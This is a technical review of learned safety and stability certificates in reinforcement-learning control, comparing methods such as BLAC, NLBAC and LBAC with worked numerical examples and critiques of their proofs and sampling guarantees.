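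Tabbara and Sibai tested their conservative barriers on two navigation tasks, one with camera images, and on two simulated robots with speed limits. They report that the barriers kept the system safer and closer to familiar states than existing methods did, with little loss of performance.

Tayal and colleagues later included the method in their vehicle test. The table gives some of their results over 500 episodes and five random seeds. Behaviour cloning copies the actions in the data, and the filters correct the actions it chooses. The in-distribution barrier treats states reached by unlikely actions as unsafe. FISOR, an offline method, learns from which states the system can stay safe and trains a policy for those states, but does not filter its actions.

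| Method | Safe episodes (%) | Reward | Safe-set volume (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning alone | 48.92 | 20.45 | 42.51 |
| With a plain neural barrier | 92.48 | 44.61 | 81.92 |
| With an in-distribution barrier | 92.87 | 48.23 | 83.32 |
| With a conservative barrier | 93.56 | 49.66 | 90.94 |
| FISOR | 95.78 | 52.33 | 90.14 |
| With V-OCBF | 98.28 | 54.93 | 92.57 |

Any of the learned filters provides most of the improvement over behaviour cloning. The conservative barrier's safe set here is nearly as large as V-OCBF's and slightly larger than FISOR's, although Tayal and colleagues criticise conservative barriers for substantially underestimating the true safe region. The size of the set alone therefore can't explain the conservative barrier's lower safety rate. On five simulated robots with speed limits, V-OCBF again had the fewest violations, and the three other barrier methods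 became much worse as the number of state variables grew.

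## What happens when the safety and stability constraints conflict?

A controller that must satisfy both a barrier condition and a Lyapunov condition can reach a state where some actions satisfy each condition but none satisfies both. This happens most easily when an obstacle lies between the system and its goal.

Suppose an agent at (0.45, 0) has to reach a goal at (2, 0), and a round obstacle of radius 0.5 is centred at (1, 0). The agent can move up to 0.1 in any direction per step. Let L be the distance to the goal, with β = 0.05, and h the distance to the obstacle's edge, with η = 0.2.

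L is 1.55, so the Lyapunov condition requires it to fall to 1.4725 or less. The barrier value h is 0.05, so the barrier condition requires it to be at least 0.04 after the move, which means staying at least 0.54 from the obstacle's centre. A full step straight ahead meets the Lyapunov condition but lands inside the obstacle. The widest turn that still meets the Lyapunov condition is a step of (0.079, 0.062), which also lands inside, 0.475 from the centre, so no step satisfies both conditions.

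The best step that the barrier condition allows, (0.019, 0.098), is almost sideways and lowers L by about 1 per cent, so the two conditions would be compatible at this state with β = 0.01. But a smaller β doesn't help an agent touching a wide, flat wall 1.5 from the goal, because a sideways step of 0.1 raises L to 1.503 and every step that lowers L goes into the wall.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) showed in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that combining the safety and stability constraints in a quadratic program solved at each step can create resting points away from the goal, particularly at the edge of the unsafe set. Some of these points are stable, so the system returns to them after a small push. They can occur even in a linear system with one convex obstacle. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical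 Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives conditions for unwanted resting points that also cover safety filters, so dropping the Lyapunov constraint and filtering a goal-seeking controller instead doesn't necessarily remove them. Kushwaha and Biron list satisfying both constraints under model uncertainty as the open problem for combined methods.

### Why a learned Lyapunov function may avoid the conflict

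The barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic (BLAC) learns the Lyapunov function L as the discounted sum of future distances to the goal under the current policy. This sum can fall while the agent goes around an obstacle, even if its current distance to the goal rises.

Suppose the policy in the example goes around the obstacle as closely as the barrier condition allows. It reaches the goal in 20 steps, and the distances after each step add up to about 17.0. The first step contributes 1.53, so without discounting L falls from 17.0 to 15.5, or by 9 per cent. The sideways step, which failed with plain distance, now satisfies the Lyapunov condition with β = 0.05.

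The constraints conflict again if the detour is long enough. Without discounting, each step lowers L by the cost of that step, so L falls by at least 5 per cent only if it is at most 20 times that cost. If the agent has to follow a wall for 40 steps at roughly the same distance from the goal, L is about 40 times the cost of a step and the condition fails, even if the route is the best one available.

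The policy must also have already learned the detour. If the agent gets stuck at a distance of 1.5 from the goal, L stays at 1.5/(1 − γ_c), which is 150 when γ_c = 0.99. BLAC learns L, but in its unicycle task, Zhao and colleagues show several positions near obstacles where the vehicle can still get trapped.

### BLAC's backup controller

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conflict. In the first, the safety constraint takes precedence over the stability constraint, and the agent stops near an obstacle. In the second, the target moves into a dangerous region, and following it would eventually violate the safety constraint. They prioritize safety in both cases and switch to a backup controller that treats the barriers as constraints and the Lyapunov function only as a preference.

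The backup controller starts from a nominal action u_nom and subtracts a modification m, so that the executed action is u_nom − m. It chooses m by solving

minimise ½ mᵀQm + Σ_i k_i ε_i² − κ ∇L(x) · g(x)m

subject to h_i(x̂') ≥ (1 − η) h_i(x) − ε_i for every barrier i

The first term keeps the action close to the nominal one. The last term favours actions that lower L, because subtracting a modification that would raise L lowers it. Each slack variable ε_i is the amount by which the action may violate barrier condition i. The slack ensures that the program always has a solution, even when no action meets every barrier condition.

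With the slack, the program slightly violates a barrier condition whenever that condition limits the action. This happens because a squared penalty has zero slope at zero, so a tiny violation adds almost nothing to the objective. In the example, suppose the nominal action is (0.07, 0.07), Q is the identity, κ = 0 and h is approximated linearly. The barrier condition then limits forward movement to 0.01. The program exceeds this limit by about 0.003 when k = 10 and by about 0.00003 when k = 1,000.

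The nominal action can affect whether the agent gets stuck at an obstacle. If L is the plain distance and the agent is exactly in line with the obstacle and the goal, the gradient of L has no sideways component. With a nominal action of zero, the program moves the agent forward by at most 0.01, then by less and less, until it stops at the obstacle. With a nominal action of (0.07, 0.07), the agent moves about (0.01, 0.07) and begins to go around. This may be why Zhao and colleagues set the nominal action to the maximum allowed control on the unicycle task, a choice they say encourages exploration.

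The program is quadratic only if the barriers are affine in the action. For other barriers, Zhao and colleagues suggest a linear approximation or a different type of program.

### NLBAC's second policy

In NLBAC, Zhao and colleagues replace the quadratic program with a second neural policy, which serves as a backup. They call a state infeasible if no controller can approach the goal as the Lyapunov constraint requires without immediately violating safety. They train the main policy under both the Lyapunov and barrier constraints, and the backup policy under the barrier constraints alone.

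The backup policy's objective is the value of its action followed by the main policy:

maximise E[ V_main(x') ], subject to the barrier conditions

The backup policy therefore looks for a safe step from which the main policy can do well. NLBAC trains it with SAC and the same augmented Lagrangian method, and the designer can raise its minimum randomness so that it tries more ways out of the conflict. Because it is a neural policy, it can handle obstacles of any shape and choose an action without using a model or solving an optimization program. However, NLBAC does not check that action against the barriers before the system executes it, whereas BLAC does so through its optimization program.

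The objective also assumes that the backup policy acts for one step, but in operation it may keep control for many. If leaving a deep trap takes ten steps and the main policy would return to the trap after any one of them, all safe first steps can have similar values. The backup policy then depends on its randomness to get out.

The version of NLBAC that learns its barrier from violations omits the backup policy. Zhao and colleagues assume that at an infeasible state, the trained policy has a positive chance of following the Lyapunov constraint and violating safety. The learned barrier then classifies infeasible states as unsafe. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in the limit, a system that starts in a state the policy can keep safe will avoid infeasible states.

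The proof depends on the policy sometimes making the dangerous choice. If the policy always prioritized the safety constraint and stayed in front of the obstacle, no violation would ever follow, so the barrier would classify the state as safe. The agent could then remain trapped there without a backup controller to free it.

### When to switch

Both algorithms rely on task-specific signs of trouble instead of testing whether the two constraints conflict at the current state. On the unicycle task, the backup controller takes over when the vehicle gets trapped near an obstacle. The main policy resumes control once the vehicle has moved far enough from that position, or after a time limit.

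In the car-following task, the target distance may bring the fourth car too close to the fifth. When this happens, the backup controller takes over until the fourth car is out of the danger area. NLBAC adds a time limit here too. BLAC sets the nominal velocity to zero in this task, instead of to the maximum used on the unicycle.

The designer has to decide how long a vehicle must stay still to count as trapped, how far it must move to count as free, and how long the backup controller may act. The designer must also set Q, k, κ and the nominal action for BLAC, and the minimum randomness for NLBAC. A poor trigger may interrupt a vehicle that is only moving slowly, and one based on standing still would miss a vehicle that circles in front of an obstacle. If the backup controller's time runs out while the vehicle is still trapped, the main policy regains control and may stop in the same place.

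The experiments don't show how much the backup controllers contribute, because neither paper's ablation removes them. BLAC's removes the Lyapunov constraint, and NLBAC's replaces the augmented Lagrangian method.

### One function for both aims

Du, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, avoid the conflict by replacing the two certificates with one. A control Lyapunov barrier function (CLBF) W is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. It is below a threshold ĉ at every safe state and at least ĉ at every unsafe one, including states from which the current policy will crash later. Some controller must also satisfy

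E[ W(x') ] ≤ (1 − β) W(x)

If W starts below ĉ and falls at every step, the system can't enter a state where W is at least ĉ, and it approaches the goal. Under a stochastic policy, W falls only on average, so a single step can still raise it.

Their algorithm, the Lyapunov barrier actor-critic (LBAC), is model-free in the strict sense. Its critic W(x, u) takes the action as an input, like that of the Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC), and trains on the target

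c + γ W_targ(x', π(x'))

where c is the distance to the goal. Safety enters through the stored transitions, which LBAC relabels according to where they start:

| State x | Transition used for training |
|---|---|
| In the goal region | (x, u, 0, x) |
| Safe, outside the goal region | (x, u, c, x') |
| Unsafe | (x, u, C, x) |

The goal and the obstacles thus become states that the system never leaves once it enters them. The cost is zero at the goal and C per step in an obstacle, for a discounted total of C/(1 − γ).

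C must be large enough to separate the safe states from the doomed ones. Let c_max be the highest ordinary cost and N the longest episode. A safe state reaches the goal within N steps and costs nothing afterwards, so its value is below

c_max (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ)

A doomed state reaches an obstacle within N steps and then pays C forever. Even if the steps before that cost nothing, its value is at least

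C γ^N / (1 − γ)

A threshold fits between the two if

C > c_max (1 − γ^N) / γ^N

With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 6.5 c_max for episodes of 200 steps and about 23,000 c_max for 1,000 steps, because discounting reduces the weight of a distant crash. At 1,000 steps, the critic would have to represent values above 2 million c_max for states inside an obstacle and still distinguish between safe states, whose values are all below 100 c_max. A γ closer to 1 lowers the bound considerably. Du and colleagues use γ = 0.999 and N = 200 on their quadrotor task, where the highest cost within the task's limits is about 4.2. The bound is therefore only about 0.93, and they set C to 2,000.

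The calculation leaves out policies that never crash but never reach the goal. A quadrotor that hovered forever at a cost of 2.5 per step would be safe, but its value would be 2,500, above the threshold of 2,000 that Du and colleagues use. The proof also assumes that a later crash is certain. If the chance of a crash is 1 in 100, the doomed state's guaranteed minimum value is 100 times smaller, so C has to be 100 times larger.

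### What LBAC's theorem proves

The theorem combines this separation of values with a condition on the average change in W over the states visited in an episode:

E[ W(x')·1(x') − W(x)·1(x) ] < −α E[ c·1(x) ]

Here α is a positive constant, and 1(x) is 1 at states outside both the goal region and the obstacles and 0 inside either. If both conditions hold, a system that starts at a safe state with W below ĉ reaches the goal region within N steps without entering an obstacle. A system that starts at an unsafe state reaches an obstacle within N steps.

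The average condition does not distinguish reaching the goal from crashing. If a quadrotor at W = 500 reaches the goal or hits a wall, its term drops from 500 to 0 in either case. The condition therefore shows only that the system won't stay between the goal and the obstacles indefinitely, and the proof uses the threshold ĉ to determine where it ends up.

Du and colleagues call a state safe if the current controller does not lead from it to an obstacle, so half of the theorem's conclusion follows from the definition. The theorem adds that such a state leads to the goal, and the learned W provides a way to recognise it. This test depends on the critic's accuracy: if the critic gives a value of 1,900 to a state that leads to an obstacle, the state passes the test and the system still crashes.

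### A constraint on the critic

LAC puts the decrease condition in the policy's loss, so a larger multiplier pushes the policy to change its actions. LBAC puts it in the critic's loss instead:

½ [ W(x, u) − target ]² + λ [ W(x', π(x'))·1(x') − W(x, u)·1(x) + αĉ ]

Minimising this loss updates W but not the policy. For a stored pair outside the goal and the obstacles, the term −λW(x, u) moves the best fit from the target to the target plus λ. The other term lowers the value at the next state. The critic can therefore reduce the violation by overestimating the present cost and underestimating the next one, without any change in the policy's behaviour. The squared error limits this distortion, but less effectively as λ grows. LAC keeps the stored action in its constraint to prevent a similar shortcut by the policy.

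The policy's printed objective minimises the critic's value at the stored state, W(x, π(x)), subject to a minimum level of randomness, and contains no decrease condition. The printed gradient doesn't match this objective because it differentiates the value at the next state, W(x', π(x')). LAC's constraint also uses the gradient at the next state, so the formula may have carried over from that earlier algorithm. The pseudocode refers to the objective, not to the gradient.

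The mismatch probably changes little in practice, because both versions move the policy towards lower values of W and most next states in a buffer also appear as the starting state of another transition. Anyone reimplementing LBAC still has to choose between the two versions. With the printed objective, LBAC is close to SAC with a large penalty for crashing and a modified critic.

### The quadrotor experiments

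Du and colleagues tested LBAC on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The quadrotor had to get within 0.3 metres of a target while avoiding the ground and two rectangular obstacles. One obstacle was a wall that began 0.5 metres to the side of the target.

The first controller used a model and solved a quadratic program with separate Lyapunov and barrier constraints. It easily got stuck in front of the wall and reached the target only when its path avoided the areas where the constraints conflicted. Plain distance to the target would fail here because the quadrotor has to move away from the target to get over the wall. When it is at the target's height and 5 centimetres from the wall, on the side away from the target, the target is 1.05 metres away. It cannot pass below the wall, so it has to climb half a metre to clear the top, which increases the distance to 1.16 metres.

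Du and colleagues briefly mention that they also tried separate Lyapunov and barrier functions as two critics in reinforcement learning, but training did not converge. Separate constraints can still work in reinforcement learning, since BLAC and NLBAC trained successfully with them, but both methods use dynamics models, which LBAC does not.

The main comparison tested LBAC against three model-free baselines, RCPO, SQRL and RSPO, using five random seeds. SQRL and RSPO train a second critic to estimate the risk of a future violation. LBAC, RSPO and SQRL converged within 2,300 episodes, while RCPO had not converged after 3,000. LBAC had the fewest violations during training. Using only model-free baselines makes the comparison fairer in this respect than BLAC's. But it does not include LBAC with λ fixed at zero, so the improvement might come mostly from the crash cost of 2,000 rather than the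 constraint on the critic.

Du and colleagues then examined the learned function at zero velocity after 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 episodes. The contour W = 2,000 moved closer to the obstacles as training continued, but the function still rated some unsafe places as safe, including the bottom right corner of the left obstacle. They suggest that LBAC may not have explored enough. A filter using this function would treat those places as safe. Zero velocity is also the easiest case, because a moving quadrotor needs room to stop.

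In another test, the trained controller started from evenly spread positions. Flights from the safe region reached the goal, and those from the unsafe region ended in violations. A flight that starts inside an obstacle is already a violation, so only the unsafe starts outside the obstacles are informative. Along ten trajectories, the average value of W tended to fall, which is consistent with the theorem's average condition but doesn't show that W fell at every step.

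Du and colleagues transferred controllers from the simulator to a Crazyflie 2.0, a very small quadrotor, using a motion-capture system to measure its position. They flew it from starting heights of 0.35 and 1.2 metres, and report that LBAC reached the target more reliably and more safely than the other model-free methods. They show flight paths but not success rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

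### The cost of merging

In NLBAC, Zhao and colleagues chose separate certificates so that each could be reused in tasks with a different goal or different safety constraints. LBAC's function cannot be reused this way, because its critic has to be retrained after either change. Moving the goal changes the cost of every ordinary step, and adding an obstacle changes which states make a violation unavoidable and how long the detours are.

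Keeping the safety and stability constraints separate helps most when the barriers are hand-written. A new obstacle requires one more function h, and the existing ones remain correct wherever the goal is. Learned certificates are harder to reuse because they describe a particular policy. BLAC's L sums distances along routes that avoid the old obstacles, and NLBAC's learned barrier reflects where a policy heading for the old goal crashes. Both may be useful starting points for training after the task changes, but neither is a valid certificate for the new policy.

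Two reusable certificates may also conflict when newly combined. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) calls a Lyapunov function compatible if the quadratic program has no traps, meaning stable resting points other than the goal. For some classes of system, it shows how to reshape an incompatible function into a compatible one. This keeps the certificates separate, but compatibility holds only for given dynamics and a given set of barriers, so a new obstacle can break compatibility. Moving the goal can also move the traps. *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) criticises an earlier method for escaping traps because that method's description of the safe region works only for particular goals.

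Merging also loses information, because a high value of W can mean either that a crash is coming or only that the route is long. Separate functions distinguish the two. A designer who wants the robot to approach obstacles more slowly can lower η in BLAC, but LBAC has no corresponding setting.

LBAC keeps its data when the task changes. The cost and safety label depend only on the recorded states, so the algorithm can relabel the whole buffer for a new goal or obstacle and retrain the critic without a model. The old transitions are less useful if the new route passes through places that earlier policies rarely visited.

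## What does satisfying the constraints on sampled data prove?

Zero residuals on a batch of stored states show that the current policy meets the constraints at those states, provided the model or learned certificate is accurate there. Stability and safety, however, depend on every state the system will visit later. The stability theory behind these methods requires the decrease condition to hold only on average, which makes stability easier to support with samples. An average is not enough for safety, because a single violation makes the system unsafe.

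### The stability lemma

The barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic (BLAC) takes its stability lemma from the Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC). Let c(x) be the expected distance from the goal after the policy's next move from x. Let μ be the policy's long-run distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each region of the state space. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system is stable in mean cost if there are positive constants α₁, α₂ and β such that

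α₁ c(x) ≤ L(x) ≤ α₂ c(x) at every state x

E_μ[ L(x') − L(x) ] ≤ −β E_μ[ L(x) ]

They assume that costs have an upper limit and that the policy is ergodic, meaning that the distribution of states settles into a single stationary distribution, which further steps don't change.

Han and colleagues prove LAC's version with a sum in which most terms cancel. Over N steps, the changes in L add up to its final value minus its starting value. L is never negative, so the total fall is at most the starting value. If the decrease condition holds on average over those N steps, then

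average of E[L] over N steps ≤ E[L(x₀)] / (βN)

With a starting value of 10 and β = 0.1, the average is at most 0.1 over 1,000 steps and 0.01 over 10,000. It goes to zero as N grows, and so does the average cost, because of the lower bound on L. Ergodicity extends this result from the long-run average to the limit of the expected cost.

However, ergodicity also makes the decrease condition much harder to satisfy. Under a stationary distribution, x and x' have the same distribution, so L has the same average before and after the move. The left-hand side of the condition is therefore zero, and the condition can hold only if L is zero at practically every state the system visits in the long run. The lemma thus requires the system to end up at the goal, which is what it is supposed to prove.

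A policy that keeps some randomness will usually fail this test. Suppose the velocity-controlled cart reaches its goal, but its velocity still varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. Each 0.1-second step moves it by about 0.008 metres on average, so its expected cost never goes to zero. An engineer might accept this error, but the cart is not stable in mean cost. BLAC keeps such randomness because it builds on SAC.

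The proof also assumes a fixed upper limit on the probability density of the state at all times, but a system that converges to a point can exceed any such limit because its probability concentrates in an ever smaller region. The version in Han and colleagues' earlier paper on robust control sets the limit at 1. If the cart is equally likely to start anywhere within one metre of track and halves its distance from the goal at each step, the density reaches 1,024 per metre after ten steps. This part of the argument can be repaired, because the cancelling sum doesn't need the limit if the decrease condition holds over finite runs.

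Over a finite run, the average condition can also hold even if L stops falling too early. Suppose L falls from 1 to 0.1 in one step and then stays at 0.1 because the cart has stalled. With β = 0.1, the average condition holds for every episode of up to 81 steps, because the initial fall of 0.9 offsets the later steps on which L should have fallen but did not. BLAC's constraint would detect the stall, because its residual at each later state is 0.01 and a large fall elsewhere cannot cancel it.

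### Do bounded costs give bounds on L?

Zhao and colleagues state that the discounted cost-to-go satisfies both bounds on L whenever costs are bounded. They cite *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability*, the paper that introduced ALAC, for the proof. The lower bound, L(x) ≥ c(x), follows directly because L is the present cost plus later costs, which are never negative.

The upper bound is harder to establish because the lemma requires one that shrinks to zero along with the cost. If no cost exceeds c_max, then L is at most c_max/(1 − γ_c), but this bound is the same constant everywhere.

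For example, suppose a badly trained network moves the cart back to 0.1 metres from the goal whenever the cart comes within a millimetre of it. From a state whose next move ends 1 millimetre from the goal, c is 0.001, but L is at least 0.1 with γ_c = 0.99, so the ratio L/c is about 100. If the move ends a hundredth of a millimetre away, the ratio is about 10,000. No constant α₂ works for every state, even though no cost on this part of the track is large.

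The upper bound holds if the expected cost at every later step is at most K times the present cost, which gives L(x) ≤ K c(x)/(1 − γ_c). But this condition rules out a system that starts near the goal and then moves far away, so it assumes part of the stability that the lemma is meant to prove.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, build the bounds into the function instead:

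L(x) = [ f(x) − f(0) ]² + σ c(x)

Here the goal is at zero, f is a neural network, σ is a small positive constant and c is the squared distance from the goal, capped at a maximum c̄. The second term guarantees the lower bound. If the network's output changes by at most K per unit of distance, the first term is at most K² times the squared distance, so below the cap L(x) ≤ (K² + σ) c(x). Both bounds hold for any policy, including a bad one, because the cost now depends only on the current state.

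### Errors in L and untested starting states

LAC's theorem holds for any function that meets its conditions, so L need not be the exact cost-to-go. BLAC's lemma is about the exact cost-to-go of the current policy, but the algorithm tests a network's estimate of it.

Suppose the estimate is wrong by at most e at every state. If the estimate falls by the fraction β at each step, the true function satisfies

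L(x') ≤ (1 − β) L(x) + (2 − β)e

Repeating this shows only that L eventually falls to about (2 − β)e/β or below. With β = 0.1, that is 19 times the error e. So if the network's error is 0.05, the system could stop improving at L = 0.95 without being detected.

The original theorem also requires every state in the region of interest to have a positive probability density as a starting state. BLAC's restatement omits this assumption. Without it, the average can be zero even though the policy fails from states where no episode starts. For instance, if every training run starts to the left of an obstacle, the average contains no information about starts on the right.

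A positive density removes this gap in theory, but a finite sample can still miss a small region. If one start in 1,000 leads to failure, a test needs about 3,000 independent starts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

Zhao and colleagues point out that stability in mean cost differs from Lyapunov stability, which requires a system that starts close to the goal to stay close. A system that is stable in mean cost can move far from the goal before it converges. They aim for the stronger property by requiring L to fall exponentially. That works if L falls by the fraction β at every state along the path, but the lemma requires this fall only on average.

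### Whose states are in the buffer?

The lemma's average covers the states that the current policy visits, whereas the buffer mixes states from every policy since training began. If policy k supplied a share w_k of the buffer and its state distribution is μ_k, the buffer's distribution is

D = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃ + …

For residuals that cannot be negative, D still gives some information about the current policy. Let w be the current policy's share. The other policies' states can only add to the total, so

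E_μ[R] ≤ E_D[R] / w

The same inequality applies to the share of states that violate the constraint. If the current policy supplied 1 per cent of the buffer and 0.1 per cent of all buffer states violate a constraint, up to 10 per cent of that policy's states could violate it.

No such inequality holds for LAC's signed average. Suppose the current policy's transitions make up 10 per cent of the buffer, and L rises by 0.3 on average on those transitions and falls by 0.1 on average on the rest. The average change over the whole buffer is −0.06, so L appears to decrease even though the current policy is moving away from the goal.

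In BLAC, w is tiny because the algorithm updates the policy after every step of the main controller, so the exact current policy has supplied at most one transition. The inequality is useful only if successive policies are so similar that the states recent policies visited approximate those the current policy would visit.

A related difficulty is that the lemma requires ergodicity for a policy that training has not yet produced. Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, criticise convergence proofs that assume good mixing for every policy the algorithm generates. They call this circular, because checking the assumption requires knowing the sequence of policies whose convergence the proof is about.

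Their own analysis assumes only that some policy, not necessarily one the algorithm ever uses, can get from any state to any other. The data come from a fixed behaviour policy that gives every action a positive probability, and the critic either reweights the next action or averages over the current policy's actions. With either correction, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best using a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

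This shows that an actor-critic can converge when trained on old data, but the result covers only finite sets of states and actions, with a separate table entry for each state-action pair. It also concerns reward rather than safety. If a crash lowers the reward by one unit, a policy within 0.01 of the best can still have a 1 per cent chance of crashing immediately. A behaviour policy that reaches every state also reaches the unsafe ones, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on most robots.

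### Missing transitions from the backup controller

BLAC's buffer also lacks the backup controller's transitions, as mentioned earlier. The printed algorithm of its successor, NLBAC, leaves them out too.

The buffer therefore under-represents the states where the safety and stability constraints conflict. Suppose a robot spends 35 steps of a 200-step episode in a trap, the first 5 under the main policy and the other 30 under the backup. The buffer stores only the 170 transitions made under the main policy, so the trap accounts for 3 per cent of the buffer but 17.5 per cent of the episode. If the main policy would violate a constraint at 40 per cent of the trap's states and nowhere else, the violation rate is 1.2 per cent on the buffer and 7 per cent on the states the robot visited.

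Takeovers also affect the critic. The last stored transition before a takeover ends in a state x', and the buffer may contain no transition that starts there. The critic's training target still depends on a value for x', which is then an estimate that no data have corrected.

Storing the backup's transitions would help some parts of the algorithm more than others:

- The constraints need only the starting states, because BLAC draws new actions from the current policy.
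- SAC's critic and the Gaussian process can use the full transitions, since both take account of the stored action.
- The Lyapunov network has no action input, so the backup's transitions would pull it towards the costs of a controller it isn't meant to describe.

An implementation could label each stored transition with the controller that produced it and train the Lyapunov network only on the main controller's data.

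The lemma also doesn't cover the full system with switching, because it describes a single policy whose action depends only on the present state. Whether BLAC's backup is acting can depend on how long the robot has been trapped or how long the backup has been in control. A proof for the combined system would have to include these durations in the state.

### What a batch without violations shows

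For safety, the natural quantity to estimate is the violation rate p, the chance that a randomly chosen state violates the constraint. If a batch contains n independent states and none of them violates it, the probability of such a result was (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a batch of 256, the limit is about 1.2 per cent. That is a weak guarantee for a long episode. If each step independently had a 1.2 per cent chance of a violation, about 90 per cent of 200-step episodes would contain at least one.

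To keep this figure to 1 per cent, the rate per step would have to be about 0.005 per cent, and confirming that would take about 60,000 independent steps without a violation. Testing whole episodes takes nearly the same number of steps, but doesn't assume that steps are independent. If 299 independent episodes of 200 steps each (59,800 steps in total) contain no violation, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 1 per cent of episodes would contain one.

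Samples from a replay buffer do not meet the conditions for either calculation. Neighbouring states in an episode are nearly the same, so 10,000 states from 50 episodes provide far less evidence than 10,000 states from separate episodes. Drawing random batches shuffles the states, but they still come from the same 50 episodes.

The policy has also trained on these states, so a zero residual may mean only that the network has learned to satisfy the constraint at the states where the algorithm penalised it. LAC's printed algorithm repeats its updates until the sampled condition holds, which gives a policy that still violates the constraint more chances to pass. A policy with a true violation rate of 1.2 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a check on 256 independent states. Over 14 such checks, it has about an even chance of passing at least once.

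A sound test would freeze the policy, run it from new starting states and count the violations once. This would be simpler than training because each recorded next state results from the frozen policy's own action, so one can insert that state directly into the barrier condition, without a model or a state-action certificate.

Scenario theory, a branch of optimisation, gives a similar guarantee for a certificate fitted to the samples themselves. It treats each independent sample as a constraint in a convex problem with d adjustable parameters. If the fitted solution satisfies all n constraints, the probability that its true violation rate exceeds p is at most

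Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^{n−i}

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from n. Keeping the violation rate to 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 samples for one parameter and about 1,570 for ten. Neural network training isn't convex, so this formula does not apply to it directly.

*Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) bounds the same kind of error for certificates learned from trajectories, by limiting the probability that a certificate fails on a new trajectory. Under further assumptions, the paper derives stability guarantees from this bound. The method does not need the system's equations, but it requires independent trajectories from a fixed system, and a replay buffer that records a changing policy meets neither condition.

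### Can a finite sample prove stability?

Han and colleagues' 2026 paper tries to replace the infinite average in LAC's theorem with M independent trajectories of T steps each, all from the current policy. For each transition they calculate

ΔL = L(x') − L(x) + α₃ c(x)

and require the average over all MT transitions to be at most −ε, for some positive ε. They also assume that the state distribution approaches its limit at a rate set by an exponent q between 0 and 1, with a smaller q meaning faster convergence. If

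T ≥ (b₁/ε)^{1/(1−q)}, with b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄

then they conclude that the system is stable with a probability of at least

1 − exp( −2M [ (ε − 2b₁T^{q−1}) / b₂ ]² ), with b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄

This treats each trajectory as one independent observation, which avoids the problem of neighbouring states. But the same cancelling sum that proves the original theorem shows that no data can meet both requirements. Over one trajectory, L can fall by at most its starting value, which is at most α₂c̄. The average fall per step is therefore at most α₂c̄/T, so

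ε ≤ α₂c̄ / T

The condition on T requires ε ≥ b₁/T^{1−q}. This lower bound is always larger than the largest possible ε, α₂c̄/T, because b₁ is larger than α₂c̄ and T^{1−q} is no larger than T. Longer trajectories do not help, because they lower the largest possible ε faster than they lower the required ε.

The conflict appears in Han and colleagues' settings of T = 250, c̄ = 1,000, α₃ = 0.005 and σ = 0.01, which make α₂ at least 0.01. When α₂ is 0.01, the average fall is at most 0.04 per step, but the theorem requires more than 0.06. A higher α₂ raises both numbers, but the required fall always exceeds the largest possible fall.

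The bound would be weak even without this conflict. With the term that depends on T removed, and with Han and colleagues' values of M = 20 and ε = 0.0001, it guarantees stability with a probability of only about 6 in 10 billion. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 94 billion trajectories. The bound is weak partly because the cap c̄ is large, and they acknowledge that raising the cap loosens the bound.

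Their simulation gives more useful evidence. They trained L-REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm based on the theorem, to balance a pole on a cart and hold the cart at a fixed position. In the runs they show, L-REINFORCE did both from several starting positions. With standard REINFORCE, the cart did not reach the required position and the pole kept oscillating.

The ALAC paper bounds the estimation error but doesn't claim a probability of stability. With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 and ALAC's parameters κ and ω both at 0.5, L can be as high as 100. Under the paper's bounds, estimating the average in the constraint to within 1 with 95 per cent confidence then takes about 30,000 independent trajectories. With q = 0.5, each trajectory would also need about 90,000 steps to keep the remaining difference from the infinite average to at most 1. These bounds may be far from tight,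 but they don't justify trusting one batch.

A more modest claim needs less data. Suppose M new trajectories end with costs between 0 and c̄. With 95 per cent confidence, the expected final cost is at most the sample average plus

c̄ √( ln 20 / 2M )

That margin is 27 per cent of c̄ for 20 trajectories and 1 per cent for 15,000. It applies to the cost at step T, and extending it to all later steps requires an assumption about how the system behaves after step T.

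### Covering the space between samples

A geometric argument can turn a finite set of states into a guarantee for a whole region, if nearby states behave similarly. Let g(x) be the amount by which the policy satisfies the barrier condition at x:

g(x) = h(x') − (1 − η) h(x)

Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant K, meaning it changes by at most K per unit of distance between states. If g is at least m at a sampled state, it is non-negative everywhere within a distance of m/K of that state.

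For the cart with its wall at 1 metre, suppose η is 0.2 and each step of the policy closes a tenth of the remaining distance to the goal at 0.95 metres. Then g(x) = 0.105 − 0.1x. At 0.9 metres, g is 0.015 and K is 0.1, so this one sample guarantees the condition for 0.15 metres on either side, which covers the track from 0.75 metres to the wall.

The number of samples needed to cover the state space rises steeply with the number of state variables. If each variable ranges from 0 to 1 and the samples are 0.1 apart, a grid needs 10³ points for 3 variables and 10¹³ for 13, the number in an earlier quadrotor experiment. A buffer of a million transitions could cover at most one grid cell in 10 million. Collecting 10¹³ transitions at 1,000 per second would take more than 300 years.

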